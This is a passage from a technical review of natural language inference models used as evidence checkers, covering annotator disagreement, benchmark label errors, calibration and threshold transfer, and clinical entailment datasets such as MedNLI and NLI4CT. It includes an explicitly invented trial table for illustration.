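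The clusters reflect different understandings of the words. The label for one pair depends on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and the label for another depends on whether something a person confesses must be true. Adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of each cluster's size.

More context did not make raters agree more either. In a smaller experiment, raters judged pairs as single words, as sentences, and with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading more may explain some of this increase, but the evidence that ratings formed separate clusters also grew between words and sentences, and it did not shrink with paragraphs. The test was narrow because the hypotheses came from swapping one word in a Wikipedia sentence. Still, it gives no reason to expect readers to agree more about a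 long passage than a short one.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI to build the ChaosNLI dataset. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five raters had agreed, so the results describe hard cases. Raters had to pass an entrance test, and the researchers kept checking them on pairs with obvious answers. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

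Some of the changes corrected labels that had been skewed by the small original sample. Three of the original five raters thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that the premise left this open. Other pairs remained split. When Nie and colleagues had a separate group of 100 people label a sample of the pairs, the proportions were nearly the same. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap, the two groups differed by 0.06 to 0.07.

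### What a single label loses

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Of the 100 raters, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. SNLI labels the pair entailment because three of the first five raters chose that label. If one of those three had chosen neutral, the label would be neutral.

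A classifier that predicts "neutral" for this pair is marked wrong, although half of all readers would agree with it. Training on the stored label pushes the classifier toward a high probability of entailment, such as 0.99, which is marked correct. A filter built on that classifier would present the passage as firm support, but about half the readers who opened the source would think that it does not establish the claim.

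Even a unanimous vote of five is weaker evidence than it seems. If readers in general are evenly split between two labels, five of them will all choose the same one by chance 1 time in 16.

Nie and colleagues found that classifiers from 2018 to 2020 chose the majority label about 90% of the time where readers agreed most, but only about half the time where they agreed least. The classifiers' probabilities did not show how much readers agreed. On the MultiNLI pairs, no classifier's probabilities were closer to the readers' proportions than a flat guess of one third for each label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski similarly found that BERT sometimes gave one label nearly all the probability when readers were split, and sometimes divided the probability between labels when readers agreed. A score near 0.5 from such a classifier is therefore not a reliable sign that readers would disagree.

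### NLI scores on text written by models

People wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, but a filter has to judge text written by a language model. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) combines 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, claims and paraphrases, many of them generated by models, and converts the human labels to either consistent or inconsistent with the source. It then evaluates 12 automatic measures against these labels using the area under the ROC curve.

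Their NLI model was T5-11B, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, trained on ANLI. It averaged 81.5 over nine of the datasets, where guessing would score 50. The maximum-then-average method of Laban and colleagues scored 81.4, and a method that generates questions from the text and compares the answers with the source's scored 80.7. No other measure in the main comparison scored above 72.2. Averaging the scores of the top three gave 86.0, so they made partly different mistakes. T5-11B's results ranged from 72.7 on one set of dialogues to 93.2 on a set of fact-checking claims.

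Honovich and colleagues read 80 examples where all three leading methods disagreed with the labels, and found that the label was wrong in 35. They also found 10 labelling errors in a random sample of 100 examples. If that rate is typical, even a perfect checker would be marked wrong about one time in ten.

### Whole systems and single examples

In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) used a similar NLI model to score systems that answer a question and cite a Wikipedia paragraph. The model was again T5-11B, but they trained it on a mixture of NLI and related datasets and counted a paragraph as support if it scored at least 0.5. For comparison, five trained raters judged each answer on 1,000 questions, and the majority decided whether the paragraph fully supported it.

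| How the system works | Supported, according to people | Supported, according to the NLI model |
|---|---|---|
| Searches first, then answers from the passage | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Answers from memory, then finds a source with a trained search model | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Answers from memory, then finds a source by keyword | 48.6% | 41.9% |
| Names a web page itself, without a search | 46.0% | 41.5% |

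Across all the systems, the correlation between the entailment scores and the human ratings was 0.96. The usual measure, an exact match with the answer key, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the human ratings. For example, one system said that the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from China and cited a paragraph that supports this, but exact match marked it wrong because the key accepted only England or the East India Company.

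On individual questions, however, Bohnet and colleagues found the agreement with human raters "much lower and more variable". They give no figure for it, but simple arithmetic shows how the two results can coexist. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported ones. For a system whose true share of supported answers is *b*, it reports

0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) = 0.2 + 0.6*b*.

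Three systems with true shares of 40%, 50% and 60% would get scores of 44%, 50% and 56%, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel in a total. Plotted against the true shares, the scores lie on a straight line, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though one verdict in five is wrong for every system.

Accuracy on single examples is the figure that matters for an evidence filter, because the filter acts on each passage separately and its user sees only the passages for one question. A developer deciding which of two systems cites better can rely on totals across many examples.

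One experiment in *Attributed Question Answering* came close to this use. The NLI model chose the highest-scoring of 50 paragraphs, and people judged the result. Support rose from 65.5% to 71.4% for the system that searches first, and from 55.6% to 59.0% for the best system that answers from memory. The gains are useful but smaller than the near-perfect correlation would suggest. Choosing the highest of 50 scores also favours paragraphs that scored high by mistake, a weakness shared by the maximum rule for chunks.

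### A small checker trained on missing evidence

By 2024, developers had two main choices of checker: a small trained classifier, which was cheap, or an LLM judge, which was more accurate. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, tried to close the gap with better training data. Sentences written by language models often combine several facts, each of which may depend on more than one sentence of the source, and ordinary NLI collections contain few such cases. The researchers created them as follows:

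1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic claims.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. This document supports the original claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version that omits one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that the remaining information does not fill the gap, this version counts as not supporting the claim.

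The two documents are nearly the same, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic or vocabulary. The velmitrin report would make a similar pair, because it supports the claim about adults with type 2 diabetes only if it includes the methods sentence. A second procedure starts from human-written documents and deletes one sentence at a time. Together the two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI.

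Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labeled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact, which covers news, dialogue, science and healthcare. Every checker's threshold was the midpoint of its score range, usually 0.5. The table gives the cost of checking all 13,000 test examples at the prices of the time.

| Checker | Training examples for this task | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
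| GPT-4 | none | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million weights | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | none | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore, 355 million weights | 4.7 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| T5-11B trained on mixed NLI data | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. T5-11B was trained much like the model Bohnet and colleagues used. It did far worse than MiniCheck despite being 14 times the size, so the training data mattered a lot.

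Scores vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. MiniCheck scored 86.2% on one dataset but only 59.0% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from experts. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on ExpertQA. Scores this close to chance suggest that both models may be unreliable in specialist fields such as medicine.

Splitting claims into atomic ones did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised GPT-4's by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Rewriting the claims to stand alone made no difference for GPT-4 and slightly hurt MiniCheck. Both steps may still help find the right document.

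### Checkers with equal accuracy and different verdicts

Two checkers with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about which claims to reject. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo with a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Their balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact were 76.2% and 77.4%. But on 5 of the 14 datasets in this version of the benchmark, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one checker were rejected by both.

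The checkers also differed in the kind of error they made. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse, so it would have let through fewer bad citations but discarded more good ones. Neither checker showed this pattern consistently. For both, the gap between the two rates exceeded 20 points on half of the datasets.

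Shared vocabulary explains part of the pattern. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source.

Godbole and Jia also ran the larger MiniCheck on chunks of about 500 tokens instead of whole documents. It accepted claims about 6% less often, missing more supported claims but catching more unsupported ones. The change was greatest for claims whose wording came from distant parts of the document. Checking more chunks gives the maximum rule more chances to accept a claim falsely, but the rule also cannot combine evidence from different chunks, and this second effect was larger.

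### Correcting the benchmarks

*Verify with Caution* takes the human labels as correct. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked them in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including every benchmark in LLM-AggreFact, and had four large language models judge each example. When a model disagreed with the human label, three LLM judges examined its reasoning. The researchers reviewed only the 344 examples in which all three judges accepted the reasoning.

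Of these, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and only 68 were mistakes by the models. When a strong model contradicts a benchmark and gives reasons that survive scrutiny, the label is evidently a likely source of the disagreement.

The ambiguous cases resemble the disagreements between annotators that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found. In 38% of the ambiguous cases the document was incomplete or indirect, and in 30% the wording had more than one meaning. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that H₂O is water. In one football report, a model accepted a claim about the "Red Devils" because that is a nickname for Manchester United, which a human annotator might not know.

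Wrong and ambiguous labels together made up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks. They had already removed about 42% of the examples they collected because the statements were too vague to check on their own, and they did not review every remaining label.

The corrections changed the ranking. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, multiplied by 100. The first column covers all examples with their original labels, the second covers the unambiguous examples with corrected labels, and the third covers only the ambiguous examples.

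| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion weights | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine checkers. Part of this fall probably comes from the screening procedure. An example could be corrected or removed only if a large language model had disagreed with its label, so errors that the models shared with the annotators stayed in. The researchers excluded the four screening models from the ranking, but other large models are likely to make similar judgements. The very low scores on the ambiguous cases have the same cause, since a large model had contradicted the label in every one of them.

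### Small checkers and LLM judges since 2025

A stronger reason to prefer LLM judges is how much they improve with a few worked examples, which earlier comparisons mostly left out. With nine examples in the prompt, o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 on the corrected benchmark, the best result in the study. MiniCheck, at 81.2, was close behind on ordinary claims but not on claims that require several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. On Hover, where the evidence comes from several Wikipedia articles, o1 scored 85.3 and MiniCheck 74.9.

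Better training data narrowed this gap too. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ANLI, then added 25,200 synthetic examples whose claims combine facts from several documents. Its overall score rose from 81.1 to 83.8, and its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

General models have improved greatly since o1, and prices for a given level of ability have fallen, so their accuracy lead over small checkers has probably grown and their extra cost is probably easier to afford. For a medical answer that a patient will read, an LLM judge with worked examples seems the better default. Small checkers still make sense when there are many checks to run. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 atomic claims, and testing each against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Training an answering model can require millions. A system can also combine the two, as the checker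 in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* does.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A filter's scores are calibrated if they match how often passages support their answers. For example, about 90% of passages that score around 0.9 should support their answers. To test this, a developer groups labelled passages by score and counts how many in each group do. If only 70 of 100 passages with scores around 0.9 support their answers, the filter is overconfident.

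*TRUE* reports the area under the ROC curve, which does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 but leave the area unchanged.

Tang and colleagues note that most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore change few of these checkers' verdicts. If their scores were calibrated, the checkers would rarely be wrong, but the best balanced accuracy on the paper's benchmark was about 75%, so many of the scores must be overconfident.

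When readers disagree about a passage, the correct score is harder to define. With majority labels, a calibrated score of 0.9 means that 90% of passages with that score would win a majority vote, not that 90% of readers would accept each one. For the parachute pair, a score of 0.5 would describe the readers accurately, but a classifier can't learn to produce it from majority labels and would need many ratings per passage.

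### Why a threshold may not carry over

Even well-calibrated scores lose their meaning when the share of supporting passages changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on data in which half of the passages support their answers. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. In a new collection where only 10% of passages support their answers, the odds before reading the passage are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying the two gives

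9 × 1/9 = 1,

or even odds. The same score of 0.9 now means a probability of 0.5.

| Share of passages that support the answer | What a score of 0.9 now means | Score needed for nine in ten to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.955 |
| 22% | 0.72 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.988 |

The 22% row corresponds to the medical searches that Kim and colleagues studied. This correction works only if the proportion of supporting passages has changed but supporting and non-supporting passages each look the same as before. Usually the text changes too. A new source may contain longer documents, or the answering model may copy more of the source's wording, which makes unsupported claims harder to catch. Annotators of different datasets may also apply different standards to doubtful cases. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the checkers that Godbole and Jia tested were strict on some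 datasets and lenient on others, and a base-rate formula cannot predict which datasets will fall into each group.

Godbole and Jia also tested whether a developer can tune a threshold on one answering system and use it for others. They used the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on four kinds of text. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of another system's claims that were unsupported. The last column uses the subtraction formula described earlier.

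| Text | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned threshold | Subtraction formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Answers to web questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses (Yelp) | 15.4 | 6.0 | 26.9 |

The tuned threshold helped every time, but it was always tested on the kind of text it was tuned on, so these results do not show that a threshold tuned on news would work on trial reports. It was also tuned to get the total number of acceptances right, which only requires as many false acceptances as false rejections. A medical filter may need far fewer false acceptances, and so a higher threshold.

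The subtraction formula failed on three of the four kinds of text because it depends on error rates that the researchers had to estimate from a single system. It did worst when they estimated those rates from the most accurate system, which made few unsupported claims. If a developer labels 100 claims and only five are unsupported, one more mistake on those five changes the estimated false-acceptance rate by 20 points. The labelled examples should therefore include many passages that do not support the answer.

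## Clinical notes and trial reports as tests of entailment models

Most crowd workers can label a photo caption or a news summary, but few can interpret a hospital note, so medical datasets rely on a few clinicians. As a result, these datasets are small and reflect the habits of the clinicians who wrote the examples.

### Hypotheses written by clinicians

Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, adapted the method behind SNLI to build MedNLI. They took premises from the "Past Medical History" section of notes in MIMIC-III, a hospital database. For each premise, a clinician wrote one statement that was true, one that might be true, and one that was false. In the instructions' example, the premise was that a patient had type 2 diabetes. The true statement was that the patient had a chronic condition, the possible one was that the patient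 had hypertension, and the false one was that the patient had normal insulin levels without medication. Four clinicians wrote 14,049 pairs from 4,683 premises in six weeks.

Many of the labels depend on medical knowledge. One premise reports raised levels of ALT and AST, and its hypothesis is "patient has abnormal lfts". The entailment holds only for a reader who knows that ALT and AST are liver enzymes and that LFTs are liver function tests, so the typical reader, in Korman and colleagues' terms, is a doctor here.

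In a pilot study for MedNLI, two radiologists labelled each other's pairs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. They disagreed mostly about whether a statement was definitely or only possibly true, because one of them would think of an exception, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant. An evidence filter has to make the same distinction. Romanov and Shivade had the resources for only one label per pair in the full dataset, so users cannot tell which labels other clinicians would dispute.

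### The MEDIQA competition

*Overview of the MEDIQA 2019 Shared Task* (Ben Abacha, Shivade and Demner-Fushman, 2019) describes a competition on medical entailment that 72 teams entered. In the first of its three tasks, teams trained models on MedNLI and labelled 405 new pairs. The winning team reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the organizers' baseline.

That score overstates how well the winner could judge entailment. The test pairs came in groups of three with the same premise, one for each label, so a system confident of two labels could infer the third. The winning team gave its model each pair's position in the dataset, which improved its results considerably, and the second-placed team used a rule to remove conflicts within each group. A filter in use would not receive pairs in such groups. The median score among the 17 official teams, 85.2%, is probably a better guide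 to what 2019 models could do.

The third task was much closer to evidence filtering. CHiQA, a question-answering system for the public, had retrieved several answers to each health question, and medical experts had graded them. Teams had to discard the answers that were wrong or merely related and rank the rest. The test set had 150 questions and 1,107 answers. Keeping every answer would have given an accuracy of 51.7%, and the best team reached 78.0%.

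In *Pentagon at MEDIQA 2019*, Pugaliya, Saxena and colleagues (2019) measured how much entailment contributed to their filter, which used two kinds. They applied ordinary NLI to compare sentences from two answers. They used question entailment, the competition's second task, to determine whether every answer to one question would also at least partly answer another. This let the system find questions that already had trusted answers and compare the retrieved answers with the trusted ones.

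| Information given to the filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source, length and CHiQA's ranking | 50.1% |
| Plus word counts and question-entailment scores | 61.2% |
| Plus an NLI score | 62.2% |
| Plus vectors from the question-entailment model | 69.7% |

The NLI score added only about one point. The program calculated it by treating the trusted answer as the source and applying the maximum-then-average rule that Laban and colleagues later used for summaries. The rule suits this task less well because two good answers need not entail each other. For example, one page on clubfoot may describe plaster casts and another may describe surgery.

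The team's final system, a neural network that learned to filter and rank jointly, was 76.5% accurate on the test set. Pugaliya and colleagues credit some of the improvement to richer NLI features, but they report no results for a version without those features. Their results are therefore weak evidence that NLI works as a filter, though they are good evidence that matching new questions to answered ones helps.

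### Guessing the label without the note

Romanov and Shivade had noticed that a classifier could label many MedNLI pairs from the hypothesis alone. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) investigated why. They used fastText, a simple classifier that averages the vectors of a text's words, and gave it only the hypothesis. It correctly labeled 62.6% of the test pairs, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

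The clinicians' wording was often a clue to the label. Entailed hypotheses often used general terms, such as "antibiotic" for a specific drug, or cautious ones, such as "possible" and "high risk". Neutral hypotheses tended to mention common conditions and habits, such as obesity and smoking, that might accompany or cause the patient's illness. Contradictions often described a healthy patient, with phrases like "normal heart rhythm" and "no history of cancer". Of the pairs that fitted this last pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. The other two patterns were weaker, as 57.8% of pairs with probable causes were neutral and 45.2% of pairs with general terms were entailments.

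These habits are understandable because MIMIC-III covers patients in intensive care, and the quickest way to write a false statement about one of them is to say they are healthy.

A filter that relied on such patterns would be useless for choosing between passages. If a system tests one answer against ten passages, the hypothesis is the same each time, so a classifier that ignores the premise must accept all ten or reject all ten. It could still get a respectable test score. Herlihy and Rudinger's counts show that the fastText classifier accepted 54% of the entailed hypotheses and only 21% of the others without access to the clinical notes.

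A stronger classifier uses the premise, but it can still rely on the hypothesis's wording when that is enough to label the training examples correctly. It might accept "The patient has a chronic condition" for a note that mentions no such condition, or reject "The patient has no history of cancer" when the note contains that statement. A developer can test for this by swapping each premise for an unrelated one. If the entailment scores barely change, the classifier is making little use of the premise.

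To find harder examples, Herlihy and Rudinger trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of MedNLI and set aside the pairs that the classifiers usually labelled correctly. On the remaining test pairs, a fastText classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 40% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common label. Giving fastText the premise as well lowered its accuracy on the full test set from 63% to 51%, probably because it averages word vectors and so has no way to compare two texts. The drop doesn't show that BERT and its successors ignore the premise.

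MedNLI's shortcuts matter beyond its own test set because researchers have since compared the judgements of MedNLI-trained models with those of doctors and used one of these models to reward an answering model during training.

### Statements about breast cancer trials

MedNLI's premises are single sentences, usually about one patient. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000 reports of breast cancer trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, each divided into four sections: eligibility, treatment, results and adverse events. Experts wrote 2,400 statements about these sections, 40% of which compare two trials, and each statement is labelled either entailment or contradiction. To make it harder to guess the label from the wording, the experts wrote a true statement first and then changed it into a false one of similar style and length.

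Checking the statements against trial reports requires several kinds of knowledge. The drug trastuzumab has six brand names and the gene ERBB2 more than 20 aliases, so a statement and a report may refer to the same thing in different words. One trial might admit only patients with a WHO performance score below 2. Recognizing that this excludes someone who spends more than half of the day in bed or a chair requires knowledge of how doctors assign the score. Other statements require a model to add up cardiac events of every kind in one group of patients and compare the total with another number.

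The best early models, BioBERT and BioMegatron, both trained on biomedical text, reached an F1 of only 0.644. Labelling every statement "entailment" would score 0.667, because half the statements are true and all of those would be labelled correctly. BioBERT did worse on statements that involved numbers or comparisons (0.588) than on the rest (0.686). Even when the models received just the relevant lines of each report, the best F1 was only 0.667, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty.

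Some clues to the answer evidently remain in the statements despite the careful rewriting. From the statement alone, BERT was right 60.6% of the time, whereas always choosing entailment is right only half the time. BERT scored 0.626 in this setting and 0.528 when it also had the report. Jullien and colleagues nevertheless argue that the data has little bias, because 0.626 is below the score for always choosing entailment. They also picked the training checkpoint that did best on the test set, which inflates all of BERT's figures.

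NLI4CT then became a task at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best system reached an F1 of 0.856, but most of the others were not clearly better than 0.667. Several accepted nearly every statement. One entry, which prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with a few examples, had a recall of 0.968 and a precision of 0.523. Since there were equal numbers of true and false statements, it therefore accepted about 88% of the false ones, compared with about 14% for the best system.

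### Changing a statement and checking the verdict

Good scores on the original statements could still come from shortcuts. For the 2024 competition, which Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) describe in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, the organizers altered each test statement in several ways and checked how the systems' verdicts changed. One original statement says that a treatment lasts 14 days, which the report confirms. These are its altered versions, in shortened form:

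| Altered statement | Change | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment plan has a duration of 14 days | Reworded | Entailment |
| The treatment lasts 2 weeks | Different unit | Entailment |
| A medical definition, then the original statement | Text added | Entailment |
| The treatment spans an entire year | Reworded to be false | Contradiction |
| The treatment lasts 3 hours | Number made false | Contradiction |

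ChatGPT wrote most of the alterations and people corrected them. The test set had 500 original statements and 5,000 altered ones. The organizers told the teams nothing about the kinds of change until the test was over.

They used two measures. Faithfulness covers altered statements whose correct label has changed, and only those whose original the system judged correctly:

faithfulness = verdicts that changed / all such statements

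Consistency covers altered statements whose correct label has stayed the same:

consistency = verdicts that stayed the same / all such statements

Consistency measures whether a system that accepts "14 days" also accepts "2 weeks", and faithfulness measures whether it rejects "3 hours". Neither measure is enough alone. A system that accepts everything has perfect consistency and zero faithfulness. Consistency also ignores whether the verdict is right, so a system that wrongly rejects both "14 days" and "2 weeks" still gets a perfect consistency score.

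The table shows seven of the 25 systems that the organizers analysed. F1 refers to the original statements.

| Model behind the system | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| SOLAR | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
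| BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 and DeBERTa-v3-large have almost the same F1. But when the organizers turned a true statement that the system had accepted into a false one, GPT-4 still accepted it about 5% of the time, DeBERTa about 33%, and BART 97%. For a filter, these are the false-acceptance rates on the most dangerous kind of wrong answer, one that differs from the truth by a detail. Yoran and colleagues built their filter on the same kind of network as BART, though theirs was trained differently and judged much simpler text.

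Good systems had more trouble with consistency, and only one of the 25 reached 0.8. In *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2026) analysed the errors of their 2024 entry and found that their model relied on shortcuts, especially when the wording changed but the meaning did not. In a medical system, a patient's phrasing would then affect whether the filter finds support for an answer.

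Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, however. In 1,500 of the altered statements, the organizers added a definition that does not appear in the trial report. They treat definitions as true background knowledge, but a strict checker that requires support for every claim would reject them.

In *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Liu and Thoma (2024) had Mixtral write out its reasoning before answering, repeated this several times, and took a majority vote. Writing out the reasoning improved faithfulness considerably over giving only a label, while the vote added just 0.7 to 1.3 points to each measure.

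### One trial table and three statements

An invented table for the velmitrin trial shows why the wording of a statement is such a poor guide.

| Number of patients | Velmitrin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with nausea | 30 | 12 |
| Patients with severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 3 |

Hypoglycaemia is low blood sugar. A simple filter might count how many of a statement's main words appear in the table, ignoring small words such as "no", "more", "than" and "had".

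| Statement | Correct label | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| "Nausea affected 15% of the velmitrin group." | Entailment | 2 of 5 |
| "More placebo patients than velmitrin patients had nausea." | Contradiction | 5 of 5 |
| "No velmitrin patients had severe hypoglycaemia." | Entailment | 4 of 4 |

The first statement is true because 30/200 = 15%, but the only words it shares with the table are "nausea" and "velmitrin". A classifier has to find the right row and column, divide the count by the group size and recognize the result as a percentage. If it reads the placebo column by mistake, it gets 12/200 = 6% and rejects a correct answer.

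The second statement swaps the two arms of the trial. It is false, but all its main words are in the table, so any cut-off that accepts the first statement will also accept this one. The true version, "More velmitrin patients than placebo patients had nausea", has the same words in a different order. A classifier that averages word vectors, as fastText does, would give both versions the same score.

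The third statement is a negated result, and it is true because the table shows zero cases. The word-overlap filter ignores "no", so it cannot distinguish the statement from its opposite. A classifier that had learned MedNLI's patterns could instead wrongly reject the statement, because "no" usually signals a contradiction in that dataset.

### Arithmetic and units

*Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o-mini with four smaller models on NLI4CT test statements, which an expert sorted by the kind of reasoning they need. Comparing two numbers was the easiest kind, and multi-step arithmetic was the hardest. Training the smaller models on worked examples raised their F1 by 0.096 for comparisons but only 0.047 for arithmetic.

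According to one of the harder statements, every patient in one group of a trial received a higher dose than every patient in another. The first group received 0.04 mg per kilogram of body weight and the second 0.01 mg. The dataset labels this entailment because it expects the model to assume that patients weigh between 40 and 150 kg, which gives at least 1.6 mg in the first group and at most 1.5 mg in the second. But a patient of 35 kg in the first group would receive only 1.4 mg, so a cautious checker could reasonably call the statement neutral.

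GPT-4o-mini's score depended heavily on the prompt, rising from 0.643 when it gave only a label to 0.80 when it reasoned step by step. Recall was 0.890 and precision 0.648 when it was asked to criticize and revise its own answer, compared with 0.727 and 0.832 when it was asked to translate the problem into symbols first. Since half of the statements are false, the model accepted about 48% of the false ones with the self-criticism prompt and about 15% with the symbolic prompt. The choice of prompt can therefore change a checker's strictness as much as moving a threshold does.

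GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and current models are far better at mathematics, so they are unlikely to get simple division wrong. It is less certain that they handle units correctly. The velmitrin group's HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about 10 mmol/mol in the units that many European laboratories use, and a filter should accept either version. It should reject "fell by 0.9%", which could mean a drop from 8.00% to only 7.93%. The 2024 SemEval test included changes of unit, but the organizers did not publish separate scores for them. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) varies medical number problems systematically, but its questions come from templates, so they lack much of the variety in clinicians' phrasing.

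### Claims that go beyond the trial

A checker can read every number correctly and still accept a conclusion that the numbers do not support. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested this with six models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In one example, 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the hypothesis was that the drug speeds up healing. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the wounds would have healed as fast without the drug. One response included this objection. Another accepted the claim because 40% of the wounds had healed.

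When asked directly whether such a result proves that the drug works, the models nearly always answered no. Across four kinds of reasoning, they answered 91.8% of direct questions about the underlying principles correctly but gave the expected entailment label only 25% of the time.

The 25% figure makes the models look worse than they would be as evidence filters. The dataset labels unsupported claims as contradictions, so "neutral" counts as an error, although it is the natural label for the wound example and a filter would reject the claim either way. In another group of examples, a doctor makes a diagnosis that the findings do not support, and the model must reject the diagnosis to be marked correct. That is a useful skill, but ordinary NLI takes the premise as given. The test also had only ten examples of each kind. It does show that a model may accept a causal claim from a trial that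 can't establish it, and a developer could guard against this by adding a separate check for a comparison group.

### Negation

Negative findings are common in medicine, and models have often misread them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) includes a guideline stating that dry needling "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain when combined with standard physiotherapy. Asked whether it provides an additional benefit, GPT-4o-mini answered yes. On questions from guidelines of this kind, the model was right 56.3% of the time overall, but only 31.6% when the correct answer was no. A checker with the same weakness would wrongly cite the guideline as evidence that adding dry needling helps.

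Small models also have trouble with negation outside medicine. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-4B's F1 at detecting invented content fell from 83.6 to 39.8 on one dataset when the text was negated. Larger and newer models have trouble too. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example naming Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Those models had to answer from memory. Judging a negated sentence with the source in view is probably easier, so a filter's error rates may be much lower.

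Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, built a system for a competition that required medical answers to include both supporting and contradicting evidence. Vector search failed almost completely because a statement and its negation had nearly the same vector. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.023, roughly what a system would score if the first useful document always appeared in 43rd place. A search would return both "Velmitrin lowered HbA1c" and "Velmitrin did not lower HbA1c" for the same question, so the filter would have to tell them apart.

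### Abbreviations

Clinical notes are full of abbreviations, many with several meanings. "PAC" can refer to post-anaesthesia care or to a system for storing medical images, and "SBP" can mean systolic blood pressure or spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, a serious abdominal infection. If the classifier misinterprets an abbreviation, it may find a contradiction where there is none or accept a note about something else as evidence.

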